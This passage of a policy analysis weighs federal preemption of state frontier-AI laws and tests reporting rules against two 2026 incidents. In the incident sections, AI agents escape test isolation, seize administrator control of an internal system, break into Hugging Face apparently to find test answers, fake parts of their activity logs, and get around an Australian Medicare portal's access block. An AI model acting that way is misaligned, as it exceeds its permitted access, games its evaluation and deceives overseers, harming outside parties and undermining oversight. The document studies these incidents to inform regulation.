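Some of the history fits badly with the idea that Congress must replace the state rules it blocks. In 1978 Congress freed airlines from much federal regulation while also barring states from regulating them. Bullock accepts this but replies that Congress had made a deliberate choice about a narrow subject it understood well. That reply would not justify the AI moratorium, but it shows that a federal replacement is not always necessary. Section 230 fits even less well, because it limited platforms' liability under state law decades before Congress considered a duty of care for them.

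Courts can also read narrow wording broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the airline law stopped states from using their ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The AI proposals all exempt generally applicable laws from preemption in some form, and *Morales* is a good reason to keep that exemption.

A federal rule can cover the same subject as a state law and still be weaker. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker national standard, which gave shoppers less information. Most experts thought such food posed no additional risk, so the loss may have been small, but a weak federal rule on stolen model weights could do much more harm.

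Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that this history does not show that Congress always got the balance right, but the advice is still a useful check on a draft. The moratorium fails that check completely. The June draft fails on scope, because it would have displaced state rules on the development of all models while regulating only frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer on scope but gets the timing wrong. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would displace state duties on the day the president signed the bill, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. California's framework duty could therefore end a year before developers had to publish a federal one.

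#### The California waiver

Vehicle emissions law is a compromise between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers argued that California was a special case until New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits, and then asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face two sets of rules instead of fifty.

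A similar clause for frontier AI could let one state go beyond the federal duties and let others copy its rules word for word. This would limit compliance costs because developers would face at most two sets of rules, but people in Ohio would still have no vote on California's choices. The clause's effect would also depend on who governs in Washington. The first Trump administration withdrew part of California's waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress cancelled newer waivers in 2025. A drafter could make the waiver automatic unless a federal official shows in writing, within 90 days, that the state rule would make a catastrophe more likely or make compliance with federal law impossible.

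### Who wants which clause

Software companies' trade groups have mostly favoured a ceiling. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among the June draft's supporters. Keith quotes Matt Schruers of CCIA, who put the industry's aim more loosely at the December panel, as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question is whether the country has a harmonized approach. A company could accept a floor if states added little to it, but not if ten states each required a different audit.

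Supporters of preemption also want Congress to act quickly. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, told a panel in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). He is probably right, since each new state law gains defenders. The same difficulty gives states a reason to legislate before Congress does.

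The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized the June draft's preemption. Unions have the most to lose from a ban on state rules about hiring software and workplace surveillance. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have left those rules largely intact, because they mostly govern how employers use AI.

Some critics went further than the text supports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", which is fair, but also that it gave up child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". The draft offered licensed audits and a much larger budget for CAISI in exchange, and it kept most laws on how people use AI.

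State legislators worry about litigation as much as about the text. In their June letter against the three-year preemption, they warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. The argument between Bullock and the newsletter supports their concern, because two specialists read the same clause and disagreed about laws in Texas, Colorado and Idaho. Section 9(b) would also preempt part of a bill by Fiefia, who signed the letter. Utah could not enforce the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports, but could still require a child protection plan.

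Alan Butler of EPIC argued at the December panel that a federal law matching the strongest state protections could rely on ordinary conflict preemption instead of broadly eliminating state laws. The federal law would need at least one sentence about state law, so that courts don't find that a detailed federal system has displaced all state law in the field.

Public opinion gives a drafter little guidance. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is evidence against a moratorium with no federal rules, but it doesn't favor a floor over a ceiling, because someone who wants more regulation could want it from Congress, the states or both. Answers to a question about preemption would probably depend on whether the pollster mentioned a federal replacement. A more useful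 poll would describe the FRONTIER Act's duties and then ask whether states should be free to add to them.

### What the new Congress changes

H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January, so its sponsors will have to choose a clause before they introduce a new bill. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will therefore control the committees, so the starting text is more likely to be a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules.

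Democrats cannot pass the bill alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they need four Republicans. In 2025, Republicans who wanted a ceiling needed seven Democrats. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With everyone voting, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Obernolte's support therefore remains valuable even though his party has lost its majority. A clause that gave states a floor on some duties and industry a ceiling on others might keep his support.

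### A clause that separates the duties

Such a clause could read as follows:

> (a) A State may enforce a duty to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risk if that duty protects the public at least as well as the matching federal duty. A court shall compare one duty at a time.
>
> (b) A State may not set its own standard for training or releasing a frontier model while a federal minimum standard applies to that model.
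>
> (c) A State may suspend the use of a frontier model within its borders for up to seven days to prevent imminent mass harm. Only the Secretary of Commerce may extend the suspension.
>
> (d) A federal duty displaces a state duty only from the day developers must comply with the federal duty.
>
> (e) A State may require a copy of any federal incident report.
>
> (f) This Act displaces no other state law.

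Under this clause, California would have to shorten its 15-day reporting deadline or let the federal one replace it. It could keep its whistleblower rules, and it could keep its framework requirement for developers the federal bill doesn't cover. Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the audit was at least as thorough as the federal one. Neither state could set training standards for a model that had to meet a federal training standard. The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to show an outside assessor that their safeguards were adequate. Congress would therefore have to extend that requirement to every frontier developer if it wanted paragraph (b) to cover them all.

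Industry would have the most reason to object to paragraph (c), because losing a major model for a week could greatly harm its customers. Senators might replace it with a shorter period, or with a requirement that a federal official answer a state's request within a day. Paragraph (f) would leave lawsuits by injured people to state law, and developers would probably ask for limits on those lawsuits as well.

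The hardest words to define are "at least as well". A shorter deadline usually protects people better, but a 12-hour deadline could produce reports with too little detail to be useful. Publishing test results informs the public but might help an attacker. Federal health privacy law has a similar floor, and its regulations list what makes a state rule "more stringent", such as giving patients greater access to their records. An AI statute could likewise list earlier reports, wider coverage, more independent auditors and fewer redactions.

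Congress would also have to decide who applies the test. Under the federal law on financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. An agency could answer within months and spare developers years of uncertainty, but an administration that opposed state AI laws could rule against all of them. Courts are slower but harder for an administration to control. The statute could let the Under Secretary for AI Security issue an opinion within 90 days, leave the state duty in force in the meantime, and require a court to decide the question independently if the state or a developer disagreed.

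## Testing the division of powers on the AI incidents of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide a test of these rules. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI intended neither incident, and nobody was hurt.

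### Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

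The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and shut it down | OpenAI's security staff |
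| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes some of them could have led to an earlier response. It claims the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

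Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that claim. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour, but agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their review also did not cover May. Mission Local reports that it covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July.

### Medicare

The agent was researching public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block. OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records, only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The agent gained access early on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States.

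Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, gives some of the later dates. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* gives the date of the meeting with Sam Altman.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
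| 18 June | The agent opens the files | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident while reviewing past training and test runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 1 September | Altman meets Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and does not raise it | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody in government |
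| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | Two agencies |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | Central government |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | Central government |
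| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. For the first 55 days, neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed it. OpenAI then took 29 days to send its email, and the news took another nine days to reach that office. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days.

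OpenAI says it waited those 29 days so that it could finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. That is a reasonable aim for a final report, but it doesn't justify delaying a warning while the portal still had the weakness. The first official account was also incomplete. Marles said the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system and inferred non-public details of a New South Wales fire database, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. A law could avoid both problems by requiring a short notice within days and a fuller report later.

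### Which rules would have required a report

The table assumes that all the models involved exceeded the computing thresholds and that every regime was in force, including the New York and Illinois laws that start in January 2027. The deadlines run from 20 July for the Hugging Face incident and from 12 August for the Medicare incident, and each applies only if the incident was reportable.

| Regime | Hugging Face | Medicare | Recipient | Deadlines | Who could order a halt |
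|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | California's emergency office | 4 August; 27 August | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | DIGIT | 23 July; 15 August | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| SB 315 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 23 July; 15 August | Nobody, on safety grounds |
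| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable | Unclear | Under Secretary, plus state attorneys general who opt in | 23 July; 15 August | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU rules | Unclear | Unclear | AI Office | 25 July; 17 August, under the code of practice | European Commission, within the EU market |

#### The state statutes

The state laws cover a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm only on a catastrophic scale. Neither incident came close to meeting these conditions, so the laws would not have required a report, and New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would have made no difference.

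The remaining clause of SB 53 covers models that deceive their own developer. It excludes only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. California could have argued that this was deception outside the exclusion, but it would also have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's emergency office concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold. The Medicare agent is an easier case, because it got around an Australian website's controls and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

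Californians might have expected a different answer. When the legislature passed SB 53, a state Senate press release listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report, but left out the conditions about harm.

SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use come closer to covering the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was internal. But the duty, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, concerns a company's assessments of risk. A summary would not necessarily reveal a particular break-in, and it could arrive long after one.

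#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have applied to the Hugging Face attack. But the government would have learned little from a report due on 23 July, because OpenAI had announced its role two days earlier.

The bill could have made more difference if the takeover that staff discovered on 5 July had counted as a loss of control. OpenAI would then have had to report it by 8 July, three days before its agents entered Hugging Face. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI might argue that the takeover did not count, because the agents had taken over only its own computers and its staff had shut the system down. The summary of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office does not define "loss of control", so whether the takeover qualified would be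 open to dispute.

The same uncertainty affects the Medicare case. OpenAI could say that the agent was doing permitted research on the internet and that staff could have stopped it at any time. A regulator could answer that for eight weeks nobody at OpenAI knew the agent needed to be stopped.

A halt would have been hard to justify in either case. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's internal use as well as its release, so the power would cover OpenAI's tests. But to use it on 8 July, the Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage while knowing only that agents had taken over an internal system. In the Medicare case, nothing urgent was left to stop by August.

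The independent verification organization that the bill requires for the largest developers might have helped more. It could examine OpenAI's records at any time, including those of the June and July alerts, without waiting for the company to decide that an incident was reportable.

Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited a breakout that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Under the bill, incident reports would go to officials, but its summary lists no duty to publish them or to warn the victim.

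#### The EU rules

The five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice would matter only if the AI Act covered these incidents. That depends partly on the Act's exemption for models not yet on the market. In the Hugging Face attack, this provision might exempt the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe. OpenAI could still argue that the version under test was not the one it sold.

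The Commission gained its enforcement powers too late for the attack, and they would not have let it stop an internal test in California.

### Harm and evaluations

The harm requirement leaves a larger gap than the evaluation exclusion. Without the harm requirement, the state laws would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident as a loss of control. Removing only the evaluation exclusion would have achieved less, because the clause would still apply only if the model deceived its developer and the catastrophic risk was materially greater.

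The case for requiring companies to report only incidents that cause harm is that it gives them a clear rule and keeps the number of reports small. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of training and test runs. If it covered two billion, and one run in ten million met a broader definition, the company would have 200 incidents to report. An office with a few technical staff would struggle to investigate them all.

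If companies have to report an incident only after someone is injured, officials can't learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models gain unauthorized access to become more frequent and more serious. Legislators could limit the reporting burden by letting companies group minor incidents into a monthly report.

The evaluation exclusion also has a purpose, because developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a regulator does not need a report each time a model deceives them inside a well-contained test. The exclusion should no longer apply once a model affects a computer outside the test.

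The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California in August would close only part of the gap. As quoted by Engadget, the duty covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face incident but might not include the Medicare one, because OpenAI could say that aggregate statistics and file names are not confidential. The duty would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system, although the discovery of that takeover on 5 July gave the company its best chance to prevent the attack.

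A drafter could cover all three events with the following text:

> A developer shall notify the regulator and the owner of any affected outside system within 72 hours if its model, during training, testing or use, gains unauthorized access to another party's computers or non-public data, or takes administrator control of the developer's own systems. This duty applies whether or not anyone suffered harm.

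Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

### Which authorities acted

No government ordered OpenAI to stop anything after the Hugging Face attack. The company began shutting down the evaluation on 19 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. KQED notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but did not describe what it gave them.

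In California, the emergency office received no required report, while Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and later sued. He had leverage from outside SB 53. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI had made binding security commitments to him in 2025 to get his approval for its corporate restructuring. Other states could not count on having such an agreement.

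Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records and got little. The EU AI Office sent OpenAI a formal request for information and the FTC is investigating, but neither body has published what it obtained.

Australia had no frontier AI law. Even so, Antena 3 reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly admitted to a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also raised the breach with Altman and announced an investigation into why government systems had failed to detect it. The government set up a taskforce and now has another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

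In September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the lawmakers who wrote the three state statutes, asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their warning that progress will probably exceed "the current speed of government action". They added that such a pact would not replace laws.

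### Fit and capacity

The Hugging Face attack supports the case for a federal reporting office. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, so both California and New York had an interest in the attack, and one federal report could have served both. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation and wants an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack. The early signs support part of his argument, because the unauthorized internet access in May happened during training, when a rule limited to released models would not have applied.

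The Medicare incident shows the limits of a national system. Australia had no say over how OpenAI trained its agents, and a report to the US federal government or to California would not automatically have reached the Australian government. The channel that the United States and China announced in September would not help Australia either. A US statute could require the federal office to warn an affected government within a day, and this would not need a treaty.

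Governments must also be ready to receive reports. Nobody at Services Australia read OpenAI's email for about 36 hours, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body with the most relevant expertise, learned of the breach more than a week later. Each government could name one office that answers at all hours, and the law could require developers to contact it directly.

The cases also suggest that a legal duty to notify victims matters most when they do not know about the incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but took 29 days to tell Australia about Medicare. Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in and was investigating, while Australia knew nothing, so OpenAI was under less pressure to tell Australia. Two decisions by one company cannot establish a pattern, and the Medicare review was much larger, but the cases are a reason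 to write the duty with unaware victims in mind.

These incidents don't show how common such events are, because the public knows about them only through disclosures by the companies involved. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed others, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The known cases may be unusual, since companies may have disclosed only those that were harmless enough to admit or too visible to hide.

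Neither case involved stolen model weights, a biological weapon or a developer that refused to stop. A company that kept a dangerous model running would be a much harder test of the emergency powers, as would a disagreement between a state and a federal agency about whether to halt the same model.
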